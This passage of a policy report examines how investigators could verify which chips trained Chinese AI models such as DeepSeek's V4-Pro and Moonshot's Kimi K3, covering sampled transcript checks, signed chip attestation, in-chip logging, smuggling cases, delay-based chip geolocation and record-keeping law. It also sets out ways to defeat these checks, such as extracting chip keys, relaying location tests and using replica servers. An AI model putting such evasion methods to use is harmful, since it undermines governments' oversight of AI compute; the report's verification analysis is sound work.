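Retraining an entire large run would cost as much as the run itself, so the checker has to choose a sample. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the checker picks k segments at random, the chance of including at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a fraction f of the segments is false, each pick misses them with probability 1 − f, and the checker finds nothing only if all k picks miss. For f = 5 per cent and k = 60, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 95 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the segments are false, the checker needs about 300 picks for the same result. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than k. The checker must choose the sample after the developer has committed to the transcript, since otherwise the developer could make sure the chosen segments are genuine.

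The amount of computing needed to check the sample depends on how many segments the developer divided the run into. If V4-Pro's training had 1,000 equal segments, recomputing 60 of them would mean repeating 6 per cent of the run. That would take roughly 8,600 chip-days on B200s, or two months on about 140 chips. With 10,000 segments, recomputing 60 would take a tenth as much computing, but at 6.4 terabytes per checkpoint the developer would have to store 64,000 terabytes instead of 6,400. It would need still more storage if it also kept the running averages that most training programs use to calculate the next correction.

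The formula also assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it. If a check exposes a false segment only with probability q, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − qf)ᵏ. For q = ½ in the example above, it drops from 95 to 78 per cent. The value of q matters most when the developer has lied about its chips. If the whole run took place on undeclared Blackwell chips, f is 100 per cent, and a single reliable check would be enough. But if the difference between the chips falls within the tolerance, q is close to zero, and checking more segments barely helps. Large samples are useful mainly when the developer briefly moved the run to other chips and the checker can tell the chips apart.

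### Protected logs and signed statements from chips

A checker also wants to know that the developer did not write the records after the fact. One common protection is to chain the entries of a log together. Each entry receives a hash

hₙ = hash(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the developer deposits the latest hash with an outside party every day, that party can later prove that the log up to that day existed and has not changed. The outside party learns nothing about the contents, because nobody can work out the entries from a hash.

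Srivastava and colleagues use a related structure, a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all checkpoints into a single hash. If the developer and the checker get different results, they can compare hashes halfway along the run, then halfway along the disputed half, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons will find where the two runs first differed. This works only if honest training gives exactly the same weights every time, because even a tiny change in the weights produces a completely different hash.

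A chained log would make it hard to rewrite the hardware records, including their dates, once an investigation begins. The dates matter because the lawfulness of a rental can depend on them. But a developer that planned the deception in advance could still make false entries from the start, writing "H100" every day while training on B200s.

Attestation, a signed statement from the chip, comes closer to solving this problem. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, which the chip uses to sign statements about, for instance, the firmware (built-in software) it is running. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the manufacturer records which key belongs to which chip, the signature also reveals the chip's type, so a B200 cannot pass for an H100.

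However, Srivastava and colleagues warn that attestation loses all its guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip, and a developer has months of undisturbed physical access to thousands of chips. A developer could also cheat without extracting a key, by training on B200s, loading the finished checkpoints into a few H100s, and having those sign that they hold the weights. The signatures would be genuine, but they would not show that the H100s had done the training. To rule this out, the chips would have to sign frequently and at times the developer cannot predict, and the checker would have to compare the number of signing chips with the amount of computing the run required.

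All these methods start from a run that the developer has declared. A developer that publishes a model has to declare a run that ends at the published weights. But it can present an existing model as the starting point and not disclose how it trained that model. If it also trains a second model on smuggled chips and never publishes it, inspectors have no transcript to ask for, and the first model's records contain no gap that would reveal the second.

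### Logging inside the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model, proposes a way for governments to check whether anyone has broken agreed rules on large training runs. Chips would keep a record that could be used to find undeclared runs. The proposal includes measures for the chip, the data centre and the supply chain.

The chip's firmware briefly pauses the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory to ordinary storage. If the developer could predict these moments, it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The chip also computes a hash of the copy and either keeps it in protected memory or signs it and sends it to a trusted server. An inspector who later reads the hash can demand the matching weights, and then a training transcript that explains how they were produced.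 A developer that has no convincing transcript has effectively admitted to a hidden run.

The inspector needs to examine only a sample of the chips. The calculation is the one for segments, with chips in their place. If a share c of the developer's chips took part in the run, each chip makes r snapshots a day on average, and inspections take place every m days, then a randomly chosen chip holds evidence with probability

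q = c × (1 − e^(−rm)),

and finding such a chip with probability p takes about ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) inspections over the course of the run. Shavit works with one snapshot per chip every ten days, monthly inspections and a 90 per cent chance of success. For a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations spread over a year, a company with 100,000 H100s would have to submit to 771 chip inspections in that year. The run is almost exactly as large as the estimate for V4-Pro, so the figure gives a fair idea of the effort for a model of that kind. Searching ten million chips for a run of this size would take about 77,000 inspections a year.

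These numbers are manageable. For a somewhat later world with ten million faster chips, Shavit estimates 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The burden on developers is less certain. The chips in a large run work in step, so all of them may have to wait whenever one makes a snapshot. If each chip in a cluster of 2,000 makes one snapshot every ten days, the cluster makes one about every seven minutes. If each snapshot paused the whole run for four seconds, the run would lose about 1 per cent of its time. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent. Developers would also have to store transcripts until the inspection, and somebody would have to pay for the computers that check them.

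The proposal would provide unusually direct evidence of the type of chip. If an inspector found a hash of V4-Pro's weights inside a B200, there would be no need to infer the chip type from rounding errors. A single snapshot would show only that the chip had held the weights, perhaps to answer users' questions, but a series of snapshots matching successive checkpoints would be very hard to explain without training.

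By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. The firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt, and a developer could hide a run on those. Shavit also leaves open how to verify a transcript if the developer is willing to spend more on forging it than the original run cost. Shavit's later protocol with Choi and Duvenaud deals with part of that problem, but it is a set of tests without a proof of security.

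The simulators of 2025 and 2026 could ease another difficulty in Shavit's plan. The plan checks transcripts on a cluster that both sides trust, and this cluster must be able to reproduce training from many kinds of hardware. With an exact software model of each chip, it could check selected calculations without containing every type of chip. This would make inspections more precise, but they would still need logging firmware in the chips and inspectors in the buildings. For chips in China, both would require the Chinese government's cooperation.

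To deal with undeclared chips, Shavit proposes a directory of chip owners. Every advanced chip would enter it at the factory, and each sale would have to be recorded. Inspectors would then pick serial numbers at random and ask the registered owners to produce the chips. This would work against the smuggling route that The Information described. Once the servers had left the foreign data centre, inspectors would find the chips missing at the next random check, even if nobody discovered the training run they were used for.

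## Records held by sellers, data centres and governments

Manufacturers, server builders, carriers, landlords and public agencies all hold some information about who owns which chips, though nobody keeps a complete directory like the one Shavit proposed. An investigator may be able to obtain these records without the developer's help. But each organisation keeps records for its own purposes, so each set covers only part of a chip's route from the factory to the data centre.

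### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia gives its data-centre products serial numbers, which it uses partly to check whether a broken part is still under warranty. If someone in China asks Nvidia to repair a chip it sold to a company in Malaysia, Nvidia learns that the chip has moved. The owner of a smuggled chip can avoid this by using an independent repair shop.

Companies such as Super Micro and Dell build the chips into servers, usually eight to a machine, and sell them directly or through distributors. These companies can record which chips went into each server and who ordered it, but they often lose track of the server after the first sale. In 2024 Reuters found Super Micro servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Chinese tender documents. Super Micro replied that the suppliers "are not known Super Micro customers", according to The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned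 Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*.

When a server crosses a border, the customs entry lists the exporter, the importer, a product code, a quantity and a value. The codes are too broad to distinguish a B200 server from other powerful computers, so anyone looking for particular chips depends on the exporter's description. C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102 chips on regional routes in transactions from 2022 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. US prosecutors allege that a single scheme moved servers worth nearly forty times as much to China within a few weeks. Trade data probably miss most smuggling, because smugglers have a strong incentive to misdescribe the goods.

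The data centre has contracts with its tenants and its electricity supplier. Operators that only housed their tenants' servers may have assumed that export controls did not much concern them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU export controls and AI use restrictions in data center operations* (2025). They therefore had little reason to record who used the machines, at least until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

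A site's power contract limits how many chips it can run. In April 2026 the Malaysian landlord of Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, ended the company's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. If each B200 chip needs 1,000 watts, plus another 1,000 for cooling and the rest of the server, that capacity can run about 34,000 of them. But an operator can reserve power that it never uses, so the contract doesn't prove that any chips were there.

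### Nvidia's files on DeepSeek

A manufacturer may also know what a customer does with its chips, because its engineers help large customers use them well. The documents that the House Select Committee on China obtained from Nvidia concern such help. Nellis reports that in January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, quoted an internal Nvidia report according to which DeepSeek-V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for its full training. Sellers' records seldom link a named model to a type of chip and an amount of computing in this way.

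Nvidia's staff probably copied the figure from DeepSeek's V3 paper, published in December 2024, because the sentence in Nvidia's report matches one in the paper's abstract word for word. The figure is therefore not independent evidence. The records of the technical help are better evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, because engineers who adapt training software to a chip have to know which chip it is.

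The files do not indicate unlawful use. Nvidia had sold the H800 in China before the 2023 controls, and Moolenaar himself wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a "legitimate commercial partner". The files also cover only 2024, so they cannot show which chips DeepSeek used for V4. Support records are likely to be least complete in the cases that matter most to investigators, since a developer with smuggled Blackwell chips is unlikely to ask Nvidia for help.

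### Servers shown to inspectors

The smuggling route reported in December 2025 would have left accurate records almost all the way to the Chinese border. The Information, citing six people, reported that several thousand Blackwell chips had been smuggled. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers in Southeast Asia, then dealers dismantled them and took the parts through customs under false pretences.

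If this happened, the sales file, the first export papers and the installation report were all true when written, and the first false document was a customs declaration for the parts. A search for Blackwell servers would probably have missed that declaration. The story became public because people talked to journalists, and an investigator would need their testimony or a second visit to the foreign data centre to confirm it.

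In a case from March 2026, US prosecutors allege that smugglers also used replica servers to fool inspectors. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), they say that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers allegedly left the United States, passed through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and went on to China in unmarked boxes, with about $510 million worth taking this route between late April and mid-May 2025. Exame stressed in November that no court had found the defendants guilty.

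A co-founder of Super Micro was under indictment the same month over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, apparently in the same case, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). If insiders at a server builder took part, its sales records could list false customers or destinations, and an investigator would have to check them against the records of carriers and banks. Prosecutors had brought another case in November 2025 over chips that allegedly reached China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

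Replicas fool an inspector who only counts machines. In the March case the two sums suggest that about 20 per cent of the servers were gone. If an inspector had picked ten serial numbers at random from the seller's list and asked to see those machines, the chance of including at least one missing server would have been 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A replica with a copied label could still pass if the inspector only read the label, but it would fail if the inspector switched it on and requested a signed statement of identity from its chips.

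### Megaspeed

Singapore-based Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The newspaper put Megaspeed's spending on Nvidia chips at about $2 billion. Tom's Hardware credits a later figure of $4.6 billion to C4ADS, but NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* credits it to Bloomberg's review of trade records.

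After these purchases, Megaspeed may have sent chips on to China, a possibility US authorities have been investigating, or it may have kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies. NextShark relays a report that Megaspeed rented much of the hardware to Alibaba. Before November 2026 that could well have been lawful, depending mainly on whether Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent when it bought the chips and, on BIS's disputed reading, on how much of a site's capacity Alibaba used. Whether Megaspeed had a Chinese parent has to be checked in company registers rather than customs data.

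Counting the chips would help to decide between the two accounts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". If the count was complete and included serial numbers, it is good evidence that the chips were still in place on the day of the count. But Nvidia sold the chips and has an interest in the result. A count alone may also fail to detect replicas like those alleged in the March case.

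The US government has had access to better records than the public. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited a site with the Singaporean authorities in June. Agents interviewed Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, during the visit. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead. By late November 2026 it had charged nobody at the company, according to NextShark.

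On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them controlled US goods. BIS will deny these licences by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users, which doesn't establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Megaspeed says it complies with the export controls, and Alibaba called the listing of its Singaporean unit Apex Enterprise Solutions "erroneous".

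A company's absence from the list during the delay is also poor evidence that officials had no suspicions about it. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department had added no company since October 2025. Singh's *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens* cites a Financial Times report that the department had held back efforts to list Megaspeed.

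None of these records links a Megaspeed server to a particular model. The Hopper pattern in Alibaba's models is consistent with the H100s that Megaspeed bought, but equally consistent with H800s, which Alibaba could have bought lawfully in China before the 2023 controls.

### Moonshot

Four separate accounts describe Moonshot's access to Blackwell chips. They concern different chips, places and dates, and only two can be about the training of Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026.

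On 22 July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and used others in Thailand. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot had responded when 段 reported the claim in *Kimi K3太強引來調查！白宮控月之暗面違規使用輝達GB300晶片*. MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026) reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations groundless. But the embassy spoke mainly about intellectual property, because Kratsios had also accused Moonshot of copying from an American model.

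A week later The Information reported that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers, because no single provider had enough. Moonshot's engineers improved the network between the data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. This report links a type of chip to a specific training run, but its sources are anonymous. It is compatible with Kratsios's account, since Chinese cloud companies can operate data centres in Thailand. If both are right, the providers' customer records and the traffic between their sites would be valuable evidence.

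The third account is based on an official record. In November, Bloomberg reported finding two loan agreements in a Chinese database of secured credit managed by a unit of the People's Bank of China. Lianhe Zaobao's *文件显示月之暗面在中国租用英伟达顶级AI晶片* describes the agreements, which a company called Lingmeixin signed with Beijing Zhongguancun Bank on 4 August 2026 to finance 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips. The bank filed them two days later. According to the filing, the servers were in China and worth 432 million yuan, and their user was Moonshot.

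On 3 November Bloomberg asked Moonshot, Lingmeixin and the bank for comment. Afterwards, the documents in the database no longer mentioned Moonshot. Moonshot said it had no current business relationship with Lingmeixin, had never taken part in or authorised the loans, and knew nothing about them. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an export licence for the servers.

Somebody evidently changed the filing after Bloomberg asked about it. The change alone doesn't show whether that person removed a true name to protect Moonshot or the bank corrected a false one that Lingmeixin had supplied to get the loan. Moonshot did not file the document, so this is not a case of a developer deleting its own logs. Bloomberg could compare the two versions only because it had seen the original.

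Each server cost 13.5 million yuan, about 350 per cent more than in the United States, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. One would expect such a premium for smuggled goods, but the price could also include network equipment, maintenance or a generous valuation for the lender.

Even if the original filing was entirely true, these servers did not train the K3 that Moonshot released in July, because the contracts date from August. At eight chips each, the servers held 256 B300s, about a tenth of the 2,000 to 3,000 that Unemployment Labs estimates for K3. Moonshot could have used them to train K3 further into K3.1-Pro, but the inherited pattern in the weights would not show it. It might equally have used them to answer users' questions.

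The last account concerns chips that Moonshot apparently never used. The company had signed a $150 million contract with a Southeast Asian cloud provider for a cluster of B300s in Indonesia, to start as early as 2027, but withdrew after the remote-access rule came out. The Information reported this, and The Jakarta Post relayed it in *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot had agreed to pay about half in advance, when around 15 per cent is typical. The contract would have linked a developer, a chip and a country in one document, but a signed contract does not prove that the chips were used.

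### Tenders, licences and exposed machines

Chinese universities publish notices of what they buy, and these often name the chip. Buying restricted chips is not illegal in China, as The Straits Times noted in *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban* in January 2024, so buyers have little reason under Chinese law to leave the name out. By then, Reuters had found more than 100 tenders in which state entities bought A100s. In one example, the Harbin Institute of Technology, which was under US export restrictions, bought six A100s to train a deep-learning model.

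In November 2026 Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. In January it had signed two seven-month contracts to rent access to servers with eight H200s each, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, so the university could use at least eight chips for seven months for about half of what it later paid for two. The contracts listed their purpose as adapting existing AI models with further training.

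The two H200s can be traced back only as far as the Chinese company that sold them. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not reply to Reuters, which could not find contact details for the seller, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. BIS normally refuses licences for this university. The notices are consistent with the chips having entered China without a licence, but also with a licensed buyer having passed them on or, despite the required safeguards on remote access, rented them out.

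Reuters had the same difficulty in 2024, when it could not determine whether the chips sold by eleven little-known retailers had reached China before the controls of November 2023. Tenders also come mainly from public bodies. A private developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot can buy chips without publishing anything, so the absence of a tender is not evidence that it has no chips.

Licence applications give a government the name and address of the intended buyer, but these details are reliable only if someone checks them. The New York Times looked up two Chinese companies approved to buy H200s and found empty offices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. An empty office does not prove diversion, since a company can keep its servers elsewhere, but an official who wanted to inspect the chips would first have to find out where they were.

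Operators occasionally leave a server's monitoring page open to the internet, where anyone who scans public addresses can read the chip type and look up which company the address belongs to. The Vanguard reports that B300s were found this way on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a seller or an informant. But a network address identifies the carrier more reliably than the building, and China Telecom also operates abroad, so the chips may have been outside China. A monitoring page also doesn't normally show who is renting the machine.

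### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can prove its own location would make many of these records less important. The method combines attestation with the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The time the reply takes to arrive puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

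Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to cover the distance twice. If the reply takes t milliseconds and the chip needs at least s milliseconds to sign it, the distance d in kilometres satisfies

d ≤ 100 × (t − s).

For a server in Singapore, the approximate limits are as follows:

| Chip's location | Straight-line distance | Shortest possible delay, without signing |
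|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,430 km | 14 ms |
| Guangzhou, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 4,500 km | 45 ms |

If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur replies to a message from a nearby server within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is elsewhere, because cables do not run straight and networks get congested. A chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur might sometimes take 30 milliseconds. The checker can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. Placing servers close to the chips also helps, because a round trip from Singapore to Bangkok takes 14 milliseconds even on a perfect connection, which leaves little margin for delays.

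Variation in the signing time adds to the error. If signing takes between 5 and 15 milliseconds and the checker does not know the value for a particular reply, the checker has to assume the shortest time, which can make the distance limit up to 1,000 kilometres too large. An error of that size may not matter for telling Malaysia from Inner Mongolia, but it matters near the Chinese border, for instance in northern Vietnam.

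An owner in China can slow a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so routing the traffic through a Malaysian computer is not enough to make the chip appear to be in Malaysia. However, someone who extracts the chip's secret key can have a computer in Malaysia sign in its place. If the software times the connection separately from the signature, a computer in Malaysia can answer the timing test while the chip in China supplies the signature. The owner can also disconnect the chip or never install the software. A chip that stops answering is a reason for a visit, although it may only be broken or switched off.

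### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, uses signed data and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a chip is running in. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* describes this method, relaying a Reuters report from December 2025. Customers install a program that sends data from their servers to Nvidia's cloud service. It runs on Hopper chips and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the newer two generations have the signed proof of identity, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

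Nvidia's monitoring software was voluntary at first. Jacobs objected in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a voluntary tool can hardly stop smuggling, because operators can decline it. The software also cannot disable a chip that turns up in the wrong country. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software from all non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It also promised inspections at customers' sites after delivery.

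Nvidia's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties for operators that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia says that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that nobody can calculate the share without a total. Megaspeed's reported $4.6 billion would buy about 66,000 chips at the $70,000 per installed chip that Unemployment Labs assumes, and more if many of them were cheaper Hopper chips. The software therefore covers perhaps one or two customers of that size.

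The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Under that version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad, within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism could be software, a feature of the chip, or merely "periodic on-site audits or inventories". According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version did not require location tracking, accepted some existing business practices as sufficient and let the department waive parts of the rules.

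Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so operators could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. Her objection is sound, and the allegations about replica servers strengthen it. The department could address it by choosing a stricter mechanism or ordering inspections at short notice, since the text permits both.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.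 But after Nvidia's announcement of 30 November, it is hard to argue that no form of tracking is feasible.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, with few changes, to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package. Even if they did so at once, the requirement might not apply until late 2027 because of the one-year period, and the committee's text covers only chips that companies export or transfer from then on. It would therefore not reveal where the chips behind V4 and K3 had been.

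### From a site to a training run

Even a perfect location system would show only where a chip was, not who used it. An operator could rent a server in Malaysia to a local bank in March and to a Chinese developer in April without moving it, and every location check would give the same result. The operator's customer records would show the change if the customer gave its real name and was not renting for someone else.

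Monitoring data could give some evidence of whether chips were used to train a large model. According to Jacobs, Nvidia's software measures how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, whereas answering users' questions usually produces a load that rises and falls over the day. If 2,000 B200s in one data centre ran at a steady high load for 70 days and then stopped, an analyst could reasonably suspect a large training run. The analyst could then check whether the amount of computing fits a model released soon afterwards.

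However, many training runs would fit equally well. By the estimates in the Unemployment Labs study, the same 2,000 chips could have trained V4-Pro, K3 or a model that its developer never published. To identify the actual run, the analyst would need the operator's customer list and the developer's logs or checkpoints. Of the outside records described here, only Nvidia's files on V3 name both a chip and a finished large model, and the key figure in them probably came from DeepSeek.

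## Duties to keep records, and what a missing record shows

A customer list or training logs can help an investigator only if somebody kept them and has to hand them over. US export law requires sellers and carriers to keep commercial records, while the EU's AI Act requires many developers to document how they trained their models. A missing record is also more suspicious if someone was obliged to keep it.

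### What exporters must keep

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762*, the record-keeping part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in an export, or in a known reexport or diversion. It also applies to people abroad if another provision of the EAR requires them to keep records. Everyone covered must keep contracts, correspondence, notes, accounts and financial records about the transaction and the negotiations that led to it.

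Part 762 exempts 36 types of document, including inspection certificates and most warranty certificates, which might help to trace a server. Exporters of certain firearms must keep the serial numbers, but there is no such rule for chips. A seller that lists a chip's serial number on an invoice must keep the invoice, but Part 762 doesn't require it to list the number.

The retention period is five years from the export, the latest known reexport or diversion, or the end of the transaction, whichever comes last. If a seller ships servers to Malaysia in June 2025 and knows that the buyer moved them to China in September 2026, it must keep the records until at least September 2031. A separate Census Bureau regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, requires all parties to an export, including the carrier, to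 keep the shipping documents for five years.

Once BIS or another government agency has asked for a record, even informally, the holder may not destroy it without the agency's written permission, however old it is. Nvidia has therefore needed such permission to destroy the Megaspeed sales records that the Commerce Department requested in May 2025. A company that keeps electronic copies in place of originals needs a system that logs every change, who made it and when.

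BIS can subpoena records from people in the United States, and the Commerce Department can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. People abroad who have to keep records must also produce them on request, but Part 762 provides no comparable way to force them to comply.

The record-keeping rules in Part 762 place few duties on a developer in China. A developer that imports servers itself may be a party to the export, but one that rents chips or buys them from a local dealer has a much weaker connection to it. Training logs are not normally records of an export, so even an American developer has no general duty under Part 762 to keep logs showing which chips trained a model.

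### False statements and destroyed records

Two US criminal statutes cover the more active forms of concealment. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, a person who knowingly makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, the maximum is twenty years for altering, destroying or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one the person only expects. The EAR's § 764.2 also forbids misleading BIS or hiding a material fact from it, directly or through someone else, in an investigation or an export document.

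A press release that falsely credited Huawei's chips would not in itself break these rules, but repeating the claim in reply to a question from BIS could. A developer that gave a data centre a false name, knowing that the name would end up in a licence application, could also violate § 764.2. Deleting logs under an ordinary expiry rule is not an offence under § 1519, because there is no intent to obstruct.

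US authorities would find it hard to enforce these laws in China. The two countries have no extradition treaty, and it is unclear how far § 1519 covers a deletion that takes place abroad. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give foreign law-enforcement authorities data stored in China without official Chinese approval. An engineer in Hangzhou who deleted logs would mainly risk arrest when travelling abroad. The laws are a more serious threat to American sellers, and to foreign operators with staff or assets in the United States.

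### What developers must document in the EU

The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that place general-purpose models, such as large language models, on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include "the computational resources used to train the model" (for example, the number of operations), the training time, "other relevant details" and the energy consumption, as quoted in Prighter's *Annex XI*. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, a developer that doesn't know the energy consumption can estimate it from the computing resources.

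The annex does not mention chip type. It could fall under "other relevant details", but a developer could reasonably argue that the number of operations is enough.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. In its *Model Documentation Form*, developers state the training time in "hardware days", and the sample entry gives separate figures for Nvidia's A100 and H100. Only the AI Office may see this entry. Signatories also commit to keeping earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after the model came onto the market. If a developer later changed "B200" to "H100", the older version should still contain the original entry.

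The figures on the form provide a partial check on one another. At 35 per cent of peak speed, the roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations of V4-Pro's training would take about 143,000 days on a single B200 or 324,000 on a single H100. At full power, the chips alone would use about 3,400 megawatt-hours if they were B200s and 5,400 if they were H100s. A developer that declared 324,000 H100 days but reported the energy measured on B200s would therefore have to explain the discrepancy. It might be able to, since H100s running at 56 per cent of their peak would also need only about 3,400 megawatt-hours. It could also avoid the discrepancy by calculating the energy from the false chip type.

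DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had not signed the Code by early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way, but they don't have to use the form.

Many Chinese models may not need this documentation. Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once the training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations. V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released under the open MIT License, is about 3 per cent below that threshold by the estimate above. That estimate covers only the main part of the training, but the Commission's guidelines also count later training and the generation of synthetic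 data, so the true total is probably above the threshold. If so, DeepSeek has to document V4-Pro but may still be exempt for the smaller V4-Flash.

### What the Commission can request

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model and request access to the source code. That code may contain signs of which chip was used for training.

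The Commission could probably justify a question about the chip type, because it needs that information to check the figures for computation and energy. It could ask DeepSeek for these figures to find out whether V4-Pro is exempt. But training on a smuggled chip does not in itself breach the AI Act, so the Commission could not use Article 91 only to help the United States enforce its export controls. It would also have to treat the answer as confidential.

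The first requests went out in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither set is reported to concern chips. In October the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which does not name them.

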